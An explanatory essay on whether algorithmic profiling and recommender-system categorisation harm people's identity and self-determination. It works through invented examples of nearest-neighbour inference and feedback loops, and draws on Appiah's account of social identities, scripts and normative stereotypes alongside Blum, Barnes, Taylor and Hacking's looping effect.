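# Whether stereotyping and group categorisation by algorithms harm individual identity and self-determination

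## How algorithms sort people, and what harm to an identity could mean

Algorithmic profiling is the use of computer programs to infer facts about a person, or predict what they will do, from data about them and about people like them. Banks use it to estimate who will repay a loan, insurers to set premiums, and social media companies to choose the posts and adverts that each user sees. The program assigns people to groups, and the organisation that runs it treats them accordingly. Some of these groups are familiar, such as women or people over 40, while others have no name and exist only as patterns in data. Profiling can clearly deprive people of money and opportunities, but philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether it can also harm people's sense of who they are, or their ability to shape their own lives.

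A stereotype is a belief, true or false, about what typical members of a group are like. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah holds that stereotypes affect people through social identities, which are group labels with a shared idea of who they apply to. Some of the people labelled adopt the label as their own, and other people act on it. Algorithmic profiling also draws conclusions about individuals from their groups, so it might affect people in the same way. But many of the groups it produces have no label for anyone to adopt, and often nobody holds any beliefs about them.

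Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, counted an average of 3.60 billion daily users across its apps in June 2026. The company personalises what they see, and Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would also use people's exchanges with its AI features to choose posts and adverts. More than a billion people a month were using its AI assistant by then.

### From a click to a decision

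Profiling starts with a record of what someone clicks on, buys and searches for, and how long they spend on a video. People state some of this information outright, such as their profession, but they only "give off" much of it through the company they keep and the things they look at. *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts* (Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues, 2022) calls these explicit and implicit identity claims.

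A program then turns the record into features, numbers that each measure one thing, such as how often a person shops online. Bjerring and Busch (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and identity*, describe the result as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Each feature is one dimension, and the person's numbers are the coordinates.

The program can then predict a label, such as "under 18" or "likely to repay", using a rule it derived from earlier cases where the answer was known. Or it can measure how similar the person is to other people and predict that they will do what the most similar people did. Both methods draw conclusions about one person from others who "appear statistically similar", in the words of the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European Union privacy regulators.

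The algorithm's output is usually a score. On social media, a recommender system, the program that selects and orders what a user sees, scores each post separately for each user. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula that adds the predicted probability of a "like", three times that of a comment and ten times that of a share, with deductions for things like clickbait. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking post X and a 1% chance of sharing it, compared with 10% and 5% for post Y. If everything else is equal, X scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and Y scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Y therefore appears above X in the feed, although the user is three times as likely to like X.

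The last step is the treatment, which may be an advert, a price, a place in a queue or a refusal. A person may decide after looking at the score, as when a bank employee reads a credit profile before granting a mortgage, or the program may decide without human review. Automation alone does not amount to profiling. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of a speed camera, which can trigger a fine without any assessment of the driver. If the size of the fine depended on the driver's habits over several months, it would rest on a profile. A shop that only counts how many of its customers are over 60 is not profiling them either, because it draws no conclusion about any one of them.

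In this invented example of how one person acquires another's tastes, a video site has three established users and a new one, Dev. The table shows how many videos on each subject each user watched to the end, out of ten offered. Dev has not yet come across a camping video.

| User | Cookery | Running | Gardening | Camping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Ben | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
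| Dev | 7 | 2 | 5 | ? |

To find Dev's nearest neighbour, the program subtracts each of the other users' scores from Dev's on the first three subjects, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The distance to Ana is √(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.7. The distance to Chloe is √(4 + 9 + 16), about 5.4, and to Ben √(36 + 49 + 25), about 10.5. Ana is nearest, so the program fills Dev's empty cell with Ana's 9. If the site advertises tents to everyone who scores 7 or more, it will show Dev advertisements for tents.

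The 9 describes Ana, and Dev may detest camping. Dev's score also depends on the programmer's choice of method. The programmer could just as reasonably have averaged the two nearest neighbours, in which case Ana's 9 and Chloe's 3 would have given Dev a 6 and no tents, even though Dev had done nothing differently. The record is also ambiguous. Brown points out that a user may let a video run because it is good, because it is garish, or because their spouse has started talking to them, and the number of seconds recorded is the same in each case.

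Real systems work with far more users and features, but according to Brown, most social media recommenders still rely mainly on how similar users responded to similar posts. Age, sex, location and friendships all help determine which users count as similar, but past behaviour matters most.

### Three kinds of algorithmic category

An algorithmic category is any group to which a system assigns people, whether or not people recognise the group. Three kinds matter for questions about identity because they differ in how well a member could understand them.

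Familiar groups are those that people already use to describe themselves and each other, such as age groups, sexes and religions. Users may declare their membership, or a program may infer it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether the owner of a ChatGPT account is under 18, using signals such as the age of the account and the hours at which someone uses it. If the model predicts that the owner is probably under 18, ChatGPT restricts certain material, including graphic violence and romantic role play. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation among the signals, and explains that the model can classify users as teenagers even if they gave an adult's date of birth. Users can check their age category in the settings, and adults wrongly classified as teenagers can verify their age with a selfie or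 an identity document.

An algorithm can infer a person's group without anyone intending it to. In 2018, Black Netflix users reported that the service seemed to be choosing films for them by race. Brown treats this pattern as a by-product of a search for whatever predicted viewing. In the invented case, if Ana had given her age as 63, a program might well put Dev in the same age group.

Named segments are groups that somebody has put together for a purpose, usually to sell something. Data brokers, firms that collect personal data from many sources, divide people into segments and sell the results to advertisers. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, lists dog owners, "sad teens" and video gamers among the groups that companies already use for advertising and pricing. Anyone can understand such a name, but few of the people in the segment will have heard that they belong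 to it. *The Group Right to Mutual Privacy* makes that point about the segment "male sports enthusiast". The line between named segments and familiar groups is not sharp, because many people call themselves gamers and a marketing term can pass into ordinary speech.

Opaque categories have no public name, and their members cannot see them. Wachter describes groups that programs build from mouse movements, web traffic or single pixels in a picture, and calls them "incomprehensible" because people can attach no meaning to the features that define them. Ana and Dev are in a tiny category of this kind. No word exists for people who score near (8, 1, 6), neither of them knows about the other, and a few evenings of different viewing would move Dev next to Chloe. Teenagers would learn something, perhaps something painful, if a company published its list of "sad teens", but most members of an opaque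 category would learn very little from seeing its coordinates.

### Identity, self-concept and self-determination

Philosophers use "identity" in two senses. The first is whatever makes someone the same person over time, for example what makes a woman of sixty the same person she was at six. The theories that Bjerring and Busch review explain this by the continuity of the body, or of memories, beliefs and desires. The second is who someone is: their character, commitments, group memberships and place among other people. Valentini reduces this sense to the question "Who is this person?" in *On public-identity disempowerment*. The debate about profiling concerns harm to identity in this second sense.

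A person's self-concept is their own view of who they are, while a public identity is who a given group of other people take them to be. Valentini, who argues that people have a strong interest in being able to show others what kind of person they are, gives the example of a man who thinks he is generous but whose family and friends correctly see him as stingy. One person can have several public identities, since colleagues and relatives may see them differently. Bank staff who read a person's credit score are another such group. If a program refuses the loan and no employee reads the score, it is less clear whether the applicant has a public identity at the bank, because there may be nobody there who has formed a view of them.

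Self-determination is a person's ability to shape their life and self-concept through reasons and choices they can call their own. Engelmann and colleagues derive two conditions for self-determination over the self-concept from three philosophical theories of the person. People must be able to justify the main elements of their view of themselves, and they must have some control over those elements. Self-determination over one's life is broader. Wachter, for example, asks whether people can control the criteria others use to make decisions about them and can "steer their path in life".

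Neither condition requires independence from other people. Parents, friends and teachers influence how everyone sees themselves, often for the better, and a daughter who takes up medicine on her mother's advice has not lost her self-determination. So a change in someone's self-concept after contact with an algorithm is a harm only if it leaves them with a false view of themselves, narrows their choices, or bypasses their own reasons.

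### Four ways an identity could suffer

The best-known complaint against profiling is that it deprives people of some good. The European Data Protection Board's page *Automated decision making, profiling and Online tracking* gives the example of automatic rejection for a loan or a job. Such losses can occur without affecting a person's self-concept. Milano and Prunkl (2024), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, discuss a US health-care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. It measured health by the amount spent on a patient's care in a year, and Black patients had used less health care because they had poorer access to it. The injustice was serious, but the patients did not know that the algorithm was assessing them, so the score can hardly have changed how they saw themselves.

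Conversely, a girl who sees slimming adverts every day may come to think of herself as fat without losing any money or opportunity. A single refusal can both deny someone an opportunity and damage how they see themselves. *Track Thyself?* observes that job applicants learn from an algorithm whether they are the kind of person who gets the work, though they may not learn whether they are suited to it.

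Harm to identity could take four forms:

1. Taking on the label. A person learns or guesses their category and starts to think of themselves as a member. After a month of tents, Dev concludes that Dev must be an outdoor type. If that is false, Dev's self-concept is worse than before. If it is true, the adverts may have done Dev a service, and Brown argues that recommendations do sometimes help people to understand themselves.

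2. Acting to fit the category. Conduct can change while the self-concept stays the same. A borrower who believes that a lender's program penalises certain purchases may stop making them, only to look like a good risk. People who live this way for long enough give up choices that they would otherwise have made.

3. Being misread by others. A recruiter sees a low score and takes a conscientious applicant for an unreliable one. The applicant has neither changed nor come to believe anything new, and the damage is to their public identity. It can happen even when the statistics are sound, because a correct average for a group may be wrong about a particular member.

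4. Being unable to see how one is classified. Milano and Prunkl identify three obstacles: people may not know that anyone is profiling them, they may know but have no means of getting at the profile, or they may get at it and be unable to interpret it. Someone in this position cannot tell why their feed, their prices or their applications turn out as they do, and has nothing definite to dispute.

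Since these harms arise under different conditions, a survey in which users report an unchanged self-concept would not show whether recruiters misread them. The possible harms also depend on how visible the category is. People cannot adopt a label they have neither seen nor guessed, so a wholly opaque category could lead to misreading and ignorance but could hardly change their self-concept. Disclosure would reduce the ignorance, but Engelmann and colleagues warn that people who can see how a machine interprets them may internalise the interpretation.

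## How stereotypes shape an identity, according to Appiah

In *Race, Culture, Identity*, Appiah (1994) argued that human races do not exist but that racial labels still greatly affect people's lives. To explain that effect, he needed an account of identity that would hold even if the beliefs behind a label were false. He therefore started from the label and looked at what people do with it, first for race and then for sex, religion, nationality and sexual orientation. He later called this approach nominalist, because it leaves open whether those who use a label are right about the people it covers. The account concerns labels that people apply to one another and does not discuss computer programs.

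### The three elements of a social identity

In *The State and the Shaping of Identity*, Appiah (2001) lists three elements of a social identity, using the letter L to stand for any label, such as "woman" or "Jewish".

The first element is a public label. Most people in the society must know that the label exists, know that others know it, and roughly agree on whom it fits. Stereotypes are central to that agreement, because they include beliefs about how to recognise people who fit the label as well as how those people behave. The agreement can be loose. People may disagree about whether Shakespeare was straight, and Black Americans may have a different idea of Black identity from other Americans. The label still works if different speakers apply it to mostly the same people.

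Identification comes next, which means that at least some Ls think of themselves as Ls in a way that makes a difference to them. It may affect their feelings, as when they are proud that another L has won something. It may also affect their actions, so that they might help a stranger because the stranger is an L too, or behave well in public for fear of discrediting other Ls. Some of the norms that come with an identity are moral and others are trivial, like the idea that real men do not cover their mouths when they laugh.

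Scanlon, in *Ideas of Identity and their Normative Status*, quotes Appiah's remark that identities give people reasons, so that someone may think "Because I am an L, I should do X". Scanlon distinguishes using an identity to justify an action, as this person does, from using it to explain one. A man's class may explain his manners even if he never thinks about it, but he has to think about his class to treat it as a reason for doing something.

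The last element is treatment. Someone treats a person as an L when part of their own reason for acting is that the person is an L. Discrimination is the obvious example, but Appiah points out that much generosity works the same way, since people often give to others because they share a religion or nation.

If any of these is missing, the label is not a full social identity. People notice wit and respond to it, for example, but the witty do not form a group, and nobody expects them to live in a particular way. In the 1994 lectures, Appiah writes that there is "a logical category but no social category" of the witty. He attributes this to present-day society rather than to wit itself, and allows that "the wit" may have been a recognised way of life in early eighteenth-century England.

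People can also feel the effects of a label without identifying with it. Appiah imagines a teenager called Joe in a small North Carolina town in the late nineteenth century. An order arrives that everyone must be either white or "colored". Joe has milky white skin and a brown-skinned grandmother. He means to join her on the "colored" side of the room, but crosses to the white side to get away from an uncle he dislikes. His choice will give him and his descendants the vote, better schools and better jobs, although his reason for it had nothing to do with race.

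Identification does not have to be voluntary either. Appiah does not remember choosing to identify as male. When nearly everyone agrees that a label applies to someone, that person can decide only how much of their life to organise around it. People whose membership is less obvious have more options. Most American Jews could avoid the label by hiding facts about their ancestry, and a white American with several ethnic backgrounds can wear an Irish pin so that others see them as Irish. Americans have less choice about race, because strangers notice it at once and so many people act on it.

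### Scripts as material and as constraint

A script is the story or pattern of conduct that a culture offers to people with a given identity. Appiah believes that people everywhere want their life stories to make sense, and that what makes sense depends partly on who they are. A religious identity may call for confirmation at puberty, and an academic one for a permanent post by the mid-thirties. Scripts also connect a life with a larger history. Someone who identifies as Jewish can hope to become the first Jewish president, which is a different ambition from becoming president.

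In the 2001 lectures, Appiah borrows the phrase "plan of life" from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal philosopher. It means a set of aims that people can fit their daily choices into and may revise over time.

Appiah argues that people make their lives by choosing from a "tool kit of options" that their society supplies. Those options include social identities, the kinds of person that the society recognises. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls the creation of such kinds "making up people". Appiah rejects both the romantic view that each person must discover a true self in defiance of family, school and convention, and the view that people can create themselves from nothing.

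The same scripts can confine people. For much of American history, the script available to Black people was one of self-hatred. The Black Power movement replaced it with positive scripts, in which being Black was a source of pride and meant refusing, among other things, to assimilate to white norms of speech and behaviour. Appiah sympathises with this change and thinks it may have been historically necessary. But the new scripts also set out proper ways of being Black, and he asks "whether we have not replaced one kind of tyranny with another". Some people would like their skin colour to be a personal matter, no more tied to a way of life than wit is. They will find that difficult if both friends and opponents expect them to follow a script. He has the same worry about gay identity.

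One identity can also crowd out a person's others. Appiah says that identities tend to "go imperial", so that people forget they are also parents, gardeners or Padres fans, and lose the connection those identities gave them with people outside the group.

Other people's stereotypes can confine someone even when they are flattering, as with the "model minority", the image of Asian Americans as hard-working and good at certain subjects. Lau (2010), in *Identity Scripts & Democratic Deliberation*, uses "script" slightly differently from Appiah, to mean a cluster of stereotypes that others apply to a person, whether or not the person accepts any of them. The stereotypes in a cluster support one another. If an Asian American man is quiet and speaks with an accent, people who think in stereotypes will tend to infer that he is also industrious. The same cluster also includes insulting stereotypes,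 that he is unmanly and a disloyal foreigner. All of these are hard for him to shed, because observers tend to notice behaviour that fits a stereotype and overlook behaviour that does not.

Appiah supports his claim that scripts become tyrannies with examples from American life. He does not estimate how many people feel confined, and someone may follow a script closely because it suits them. But his argument implies that asking people whether they find a stereotype flattering is a poor way to detect harm, because the harm comes from other people's demands, which can be just as confining when the stereotype is flattering.

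### The dispute with Post and three kinds of stereotype

Appiah discussed the word "stereotype" in a reply to Robert Post, an American legal scholar. Post proposed thinking of antidiscrimination law as a means of transforming the social practices that sustain categories like race and gender. The law is usually understood as a way to make characteristics such as race and sex invisible to employers, so that prejudice cannot distort their decisions. Gerstmann (2004), in a review of *Prejudicial Appearances*, credits Post with showing that courts do not apply it this way. For example, a court that stops a firm from penalising forceful women changes what being a woman at that firm involves, but does not make their sex invisible.

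Appiah (2000), in *Stereotypes and the Shaping of Identity*, accepted much of Post's argument. He agreed that it was unhelpful to think of equality as sameness, and that the law could reshape identities instead of ignoring them. But he objected that Post had said very little about which changes would be good. Without some standard, a government could defend a campaign to return women to the home as one more reshaping of an identity. Appiah looked for that standard in the liberal values of autonomy, dignity and individuality. The book version of the exchange also included a reply by the philosopher Judith Butler, who questioned whether the law should endorse any practice that defines persons.

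Appiah also criticised judges for using "stereotype" to cover several separate problems. Stereotypes can be statistical, false or normative. A statistical stereotype ascribes to a person a property that really is more common in their group. Shaffie (2009), in *Stereotyping as Institution*, quotes Appiah's phrase "a statistical correlation" and gives the example that women are generally physically weaker than men. A false stereotype is a mistaken belief about the group. Appiah had already separated such beliefs from accurate averages in the 1994 lectures. A normative stereotype is a view of how members of a group ought to behave to be proper members of it. It rests on "a social consensus" about the norms that go with membership, according to a passage from the article quoted by Barnes (2022) in *An Account of Normative Stereotyping*.

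*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1989, helps to tell them apart. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. According to Shaffie, she had more billable hours than any other candidate that year and had brought in business worth $25 million. The firm did not make her a partner, and she sued for sex discrimination. Colleagues commenting on her candidacy had called her "macho" and recommended a course at charm school. They advised her to walk, talk and dress "more femininely", wear make-up and jewellery, and have her hair styled. Even one of her defenders praised her for maturing from a "somewhat masculine" manager into a "much more appealing lady".

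These remarks express a normative stereotype. The table sets it beside two other thoughts that a partner might have had, both invented.

| Kind of stereotype | What a partner might think | What Hopkins's record does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Women here bring in less business on average (suppose this is true) | Shows that the average is wrong about her |
| False | Women cannot win large contracts | Counts against the belief itself |
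| Normative | A woman should not be so forceful | Leaves it untouched, and may count against her |

It is hard to say what is wrong with acting on a true average, because the person who does so may have made no mistake. In 1994, Appiah imagined belonging to a group whose members score low on average in a test that predicts job performance. He himself would score high, but the test is expensive, so it may be rational for an employer not to give it to anyone from his group.

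Suppose, using invented figures, that the test costs $400 and that half the applicants from one group would pass, but only a fifth from the other. Finding one suitable candidate then costs an average of $400 ÷ 0.5 = $800 in the first group and $400 ÷ 0.2 = $2,000 in the second. An employer with plenty of applicants will test only the first group. A capable applicant from the second group could offer to pay for the test, but Appiah observes that the job would then be worth less to them than to everyone else.

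Appiah considers this unfair because it holds people back for the failings of others they cannot control. He concedes that life is full of bad luck and that a market economy cannot remove all of it. But he argues that societies already try to reduce risks that seriously harm individuals, such as car accidents and the loss of a home. Capable Black and Hispanic Americans suffer severe stress, anger and lost opportunities from constantly having to prove themselves, so this risk may deserve the same treatment.

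A false stereotype can do the same damage even though it isn't true of the group on average, but accurate information about the group would remove the employer's reason for acting on it. Such information doesn't help against a normative stereotype, because Hopkins's colleagues already knew how she behaved and objected to it. Shaffie draws on the philosopher Sophia Moreau, who distinguishes two wrongs in stereotyping: arbitrarily denying someone a benefit, and limiting their power to define and direct their own life. Hopkins suffered both, since she was denied a partnership and learned how she would have to change to get one. Lau describes the resulting bind for women in male-dominated firms, who must be assertive enough to compete but feminine enough to escape the stigma attached to aggressive women.

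Appiah does not conclude that all normative stereotypes are wrong. Scripts are made of norms, and people without scripts would have little to build a life from. According to Barnes's report of the article, Appiah asks whether people can use the norms to construct "a dignified individuality". The norm at Price Waterhouse fails that test because it made being a proper woman conflict with being good at the job.

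### Rival accounts of stereotyping

Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold on to despite evidence against them, whereas Appiah's definition allows a stereotype to be accurate. A common defence of stereotypes is that they contain a kernel of truth, for example that "Jews are stingy" is partly true because some Jews are. Blum answers that some members of every group are stingy, so this shows nothing distinctive about Jews. Showing that a trait is more common in one group than in others does not justify the stereotype either, because the trait may still be rare in all of them. If 6% of one group and 3% of another drank too much, the first group would have twice the rate, but 94% of its members would not have the problem.

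This disagreement is partly about words. Blum prefers his own definition because it separates sound generalisations from unsound ones, but he does not call the neutral definition flatly wrong. He also agrees that people can misuse a sound generalisation. For example, when he was writing, Latino students had the highest drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in American schools. He thinks a teacher would be wrong to treat a particular Latino student as a likely drop-out, but perhaps right to watch more closely for early signs of trouble and step in sooner.

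The two definitions classify beliefs that norms have made true differently. Appiah notes that some stereotypes are predictions of how Ls will behave, based on the assumption that they will conform to norms about how they should behave. If a firm promotes only soft-spoken women, its senior women will soon be soft-spoken. By Blum's definition, a partner who believes that they are may not hold a stereotype, even though the firm's own pressure made the belief true. Blum could answer that the belief is misleading because it suggests that women are soft-spoken by nature. But that objection is to what the belief implies about causes, and the belief itself remains accurate.

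Beeghly argues in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes* that philosophers should drop the view that stereotypes are false, and that people who care about social justice should welcome the change. Appiah's wider definition is also more useful for judging profiling, because a company can treat people badly by relying on correct averages.

Blum explains why a public identity is hard to correct, which Appiah's three elements leave out. He quotes the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote in 1922 that people "define first and then see". Blum imagines a man called Jim who believes that Finnish Americans are dishonest. When Jim meets one who seems honest, he either doubts what he sees or treats the person as an exception, so he keeps his view of the group. Blum thinks that even favourable stereotypes keep people from seeing differences within a group. They can also become unfavourable, as when a reputation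 for being good students becomes a reputation for being boring.

Barnes believes that Appiah coined the phrase "normative stereotyping", but offers a different account of how it leads to discrimination. In Barnes's version, a person believes that legitimate members of a group ought to have a certain property. When they see that a member lacks it, they judge that the member is not legitimate and is therefore contemptible, and they discriminate as a result. An insult like "Uncle Tom" works this way because it accuses a Black person of failing to be properly Black. Barnes contrasts this with the more familiar kind of discrimination, in which people think badly of someone for a trait they assume the whole group has.

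Appiah holds that a normative stereotype needs a social consensus, while Barnes requires only that somebody has expectations of the group. One partner with private and eccentric ideas about women could have discriminated against Hopkins in Barnes's sense, even without a social script. That makes Barnes's account better suited to small groups and lone decision-makers. It fits Hopkins's case less well. Her colleagues did not doubt that she was a woman, and one of them remarked that people minded her swearing only "because it's a lady using foul language".

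Barnes can reply that "legitimate" here means having all the properties thought proper to the group, much as a watch that keeps bad time falls short as a watch. His account would then cover colleagues who despised Hopkins as a failed woman. But it would not cover the defender who applied the same norm without contempt, praising her for becoming more ladylike, whereas Appiah's account covers both cases.

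### When influence becomes control

All scripts and stereotypes influence people's choices, so Appiah has to explain when influence becomes control. He starts from the liberal ideal that each person commands their own life, as a captain commands a ship. The captain is wronged if somebody else takes command, but not if other ships affect the course.

Appiah thinks coercion does little to explain when others take command of a person's life, because people usually call a constraint coercive only if they already consider it illegitimate. He gives the example of estate taxes, which may prevent the heir to a dukedom from living as a landed aristocrat, even if that is what he wants most. But the government need not have passed judgement on aristocratic life, and the heir still has many other choices. Conscription is different, because it leaves a young person no choice between a soldier's life and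 a mathematician's.

Appiah argues that a state owes its citizens equal consideration. Because identities are tools for making a life, the state must offer the resources that support them on equal terms. These resources include symbolic ones, such as the recognition of a marriage. A state violates this requirement when it gives heterosexual couples tax benefits, legal marriage and rules for dividing their property after a separation, but denies all this to gay couples. The public has a proper interest in the raising of children, so a state may treat parents differently from childless couples if the distinction is reasonably related to that interest, even though "parent" is also a social identity.

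Equality makes the question easier to answer, because it is simpler to find out whether a constraint applies to only some people than to measure how strongly it influences them. But equality alone does not rule out every tyranny of scripts. Suppose a firm required women to be gentle and men to be tough, and punished both equally for failing to comply. Neither sex would be worse off than the other, but everyone would have less freedom to decide what kind of person to be. To object to that firm, Appiah has to appeal to autonomy and individuality, for which there is no equally clear test.

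His argument also concerns what a state owes its citizens, whereas most of the organisations that profile people are private companies. His 1994 lectures partly address this gap. The economist Thomas Sowell had argued that a society is not responsible for group disadvantages it did not cause. Appiah replies that societies sometimes take responsibility for harms they did not cause, as the United States did in the Americans with Disabilities Act. He adds that a labour market depends on laws of contract, property and employment. When it shuts out a capable person, this is partly due to arrangements that could have been different. That gives lawmakers a reason to step in, but it does not show that the employer who skipped the test has wronged anyone, and Appiah himself calls that employer rational.

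### Taylor's case for recognition

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gives the state a more active role. He argues that people form their identities in dialogue with others, and that a demeaning image of a group "can actually distort and oppress, to the extent that the image is internalized". As Appiah reads him, Taylor wants governments to publicly recognise threatened identities so that people with those identities do not come to share the contempt of those around them.

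Appiah accepts that a hostile public identity can damage a person's self-concept. The saying that words can never hurt will not protect a gay man who walks past muttering strangers every day, or a Jewish woman who sees people spit as she passes. Neither needs a program or a profile to learn what others think.

But Appiah doubts that recognition is the right remedy. Respecting people specifically as Black or as gay requires some idea of what being Black or gay involves, so it tends to strengthen the scripts. He also finds the demand for recognition ironic, because someone who understands Black identity as resistance to white norms has little reason to want white people's approval of it, yet recognition in Taylor's sense means that kind of respect. In the 2001 lectures, Appiah explains that his first inclination was to treat identities as the American Founders treated religions. The state would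 make no identity official, and people would be free to live out their own.

Toleration of this kind may not be enough for people whose neighbours despise them, and Appiah went further. McPherson and Shelby (2004), in *Blackness and Blood*, read the same lectures as defending a state that deliberately sustains, reshapes and even creates its citizens' identities, which Appiah calls "soul-making". This brings him closer to Taylor than his criticisms suggest. He also faces the question he put to Post, because a government that reshapes identities has to decide which scripts to encourage. Public support for a Black or gay identity helps people who have made it central to their lives, but others who share the label may want to keep it in the background and could find that strangers now expect more of them.

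## Whether an algorithmic category can become a social identity

Appiah's three elements of a social identity, which are a public label, identification and treatment, describe labels that people apply to one another. He kept the same outline in a later book, *The Lies that Bind*, according to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine. The elements can also be used to test whether a group created by a program is a social identity. If it meets all three, it would be one, and could bring scripts and normative stereotypes with it. A group that fails the test may still affect its members, but Appiah's account will not explain how.

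### Four categories and three elements

Inferred gender is one example of an algorithmic category. In 2012 Google adopted a privacy policy under which it combined data from Search, Gmail and its other services into one profile per user. Users could look up the gender Google had inferred for them. *Google Thought I Was a Man* (Nautilus, 2017) is a woman's account of finding herself listed as a man.

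A credit-risk band is a range of scores that a lender treats alike, such as "subprime", lenders' term for borrowers they consider likely to default. The other two cases are hypothetical and contain the same people. In the opaque cluster, the video site groups Ana and Dev with 5,000 other users who watch similar things, and uses the group only to place adverts. The group becomes a named taste community when the site later calls it "Homesteaders" and gives it a page where members can talk to one another.

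"Man" easily qualifies as a public label, but because of ordinary language, not Google, whose program applied the word to someone hardly anyone else would call a man. "Subprime" is also a well-known word, but a label needs rough agreement on whom it fits, and people cannot tell which of their neighbours are subprime because looks and manner don't reveal a credit score. "Homesteaders" qualifies on a small scale, since Appiah allows the society to be a subculture, in this case the users of one site. The opaque cluster does not qualify, because nobody has heard of group 4,117 except perhaps an engineer.

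A category can have no public label and still be easy to understand from one sentence. One such category appears in a story from Christopher Wylie, which Fourcade and Johns (2020) retell in *Loops, ladders and links*. Wylie worked for Cambridge Analytica, a now defunct firm that used Facebook data to target American voters. He searched consumer records for people who gave money to anti-gay churches and shopped at organic food stores. He found a handful, including a woman in Fairfax County who wore yoga pants, drank kombucha and held fire-and-brimstone views on sexuality.

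Most people identify as men or women, but they did so before any program guessed their gender, and Google's guess did not make the writer identify as a man. A borrower who feels ashamed of being subprime identifies with the band to some extent. It is harder to imagine that borrower feeling proud when another subprime borrower gets a mortgage, or helping a stranger because they share a score. Some Homesteaders might well do both for other Homesteaders. Members of the unnamed cluster have no label to adopt. Experiments would be needed to show how often people adopt the labels that do exist.

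Of Appiah's conditions, the opaque cluster seems most likely to meet the one on treatment, because its members see different adverts from everyone else. But for Appiah, membership has to be part of someone's reason for acting, and a program has no reasons in this sense, so the reason must be a person's. An advertiser who pays to reach men has such a reason, and so does a lender who writes a rule to refuse everyone below a certain score. A tent maker who asks the site to find likely buyers does not, because the program may select group 4,117 without the tent maker, or perhaps anyone, ever having thought about that group.

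One could loosen the definition to count any difference in treatment that depends on membership, and the cluster would then meet one of the three elements. The looser version is better for identifying who loses money or opportunities, since the loss is the same whatever the reason for the refusal. The strict version distinguishes being treated as a certain kind of person from merely being affected by a sorting process.

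| Category | Public label | Identification | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred gender | Yes, from ordinary language | Yes, but with the ordinary label | Yes, by advertisers |
| Credit-risk band | Partly, since few can tell whom it fits | Possible, but thin | Yes, by lenders |
| Named taste community | Yes, among the site's users | Likely for some members | Yes, by members and advertisers |
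| Opaque cluster | No | No | Only on the looser definition |

The last two rows describe the same 5,002 people. Having a name and a place to meet brings them much closer to a social identity, even though their viewing habits have not changed.

### What a looping effect needs

Scientists and officials were creating categories of people long before computers, and some of those categories became identities. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) describes how this happens through what he calls the looping effect. Experts classify people, and the classification changes those people until they are "not quite the same kind of people as before". The experts' beliefs about them then no longer fit, so the classification changes too.

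Hacking's standard example is multiple personality, a psychiatric diagnosis for people who seemed to have several distinct selves. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, and some psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. More and more unhappy people then developed the symptoms that doctors expected. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added having many personalities to the standard symptoms, and therapists tried to draw out more as part of the treatment. They also proposed a cause, forgotten sexual abuse in early childhood, and patients who knew of the theory recovered such memories. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be "split" bars, where people with multiple personalities socialised, in the way that there were gay bars, but in 1991 he visited one.

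Hacking claims that having multiple personalities was not "a way to be a person" in 1955 but was by 1985. He means that in 1955 people did not experience themselves or deal with their families and employers in that way. He leaves open whether anyone had multiple personalities before the diagnosis existed. He says the same of high-functioning autism in *Making Up People*, published in the London Review of Books. People with the condition existed in 1950, but none could live as a high-functioning autistic person because the idea was not yet available.

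A loop needs more than a name to start. Hacking lists five things that interact: the classification, the people, the experts, the institutions where they meet, and the knowledge that circulates among experts and the public. For multiple personality, the institutions included clinics, conferences and television talk shows. The experts need not be scientists. Lambert, in *Hacking and Human Kinds*, stresses the role of governments, whose nineteenth-century classification of motives for suicide helped to create the suicide note.

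A classification can affect someone who does not know about it. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, quote Hacking's definition, under which classifications affect people "when known by people or those around them" and used in institutions. A small child may never have heard of autism, but parents and teachers who know of it will treat the child differently. However, Hacking denies that "interactive kinds" are a distinct class and expects every case to differ, so anyone who suspects a loop between a classification and the people it describes has to trace it in that case.

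Three of the four categories could take part in a looping effect. Gender plainly can, and credit scoring has its own experts, institutions and popular advice. The Homesteaders may be more like "hip" and "square", slang terms that the London Review of Books essay says produced two new kinds of people without any help from science. Both soon went out of fashion. The opaque cluster has a company and engineers behind it, but neither its members nor the people around them know that it exists, so it cannot loop in this way.

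### A loop through data alone

Farrell and Fourcade argue that digital classification often replaces a feedback loop that depends on people's awareness of their category with one in which nobody has to think about the category. Programs categorise people without their knowledge, record how they respond, and reclassify them. If people behave differently, the model will change when the company retrains it on newer data.

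Suppose Dev likes camping and cookery equally and finishes half the videos shown on either subject. Because of Ana, the site first shows Dev six camping videos and four cookery videos, and Dev finishes three on camping and two on cookery. The retrained program calculates that camping makes up 60% of Dev's viewing and serves six and four again. If the site had started with two camping videos and eight on cookery, Dev would have finished one and four, and the program would have kept serving two and eight. Either way, the record appears to confirm the first guess, although Dev has no preference. If the program also replaced one video on the less-watched subject with one on the leading subject at each retraining, Dev's feed of six and four would be all camping after four rounds.

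An engineer could prevent this by dividing the number of videos Dev finished by the number shown, which gives one half for both subjects. The loop can also correct mistakes. If Dev hated camping and abandoned the videos, the program would soon stop showing them without Dev having to complain.

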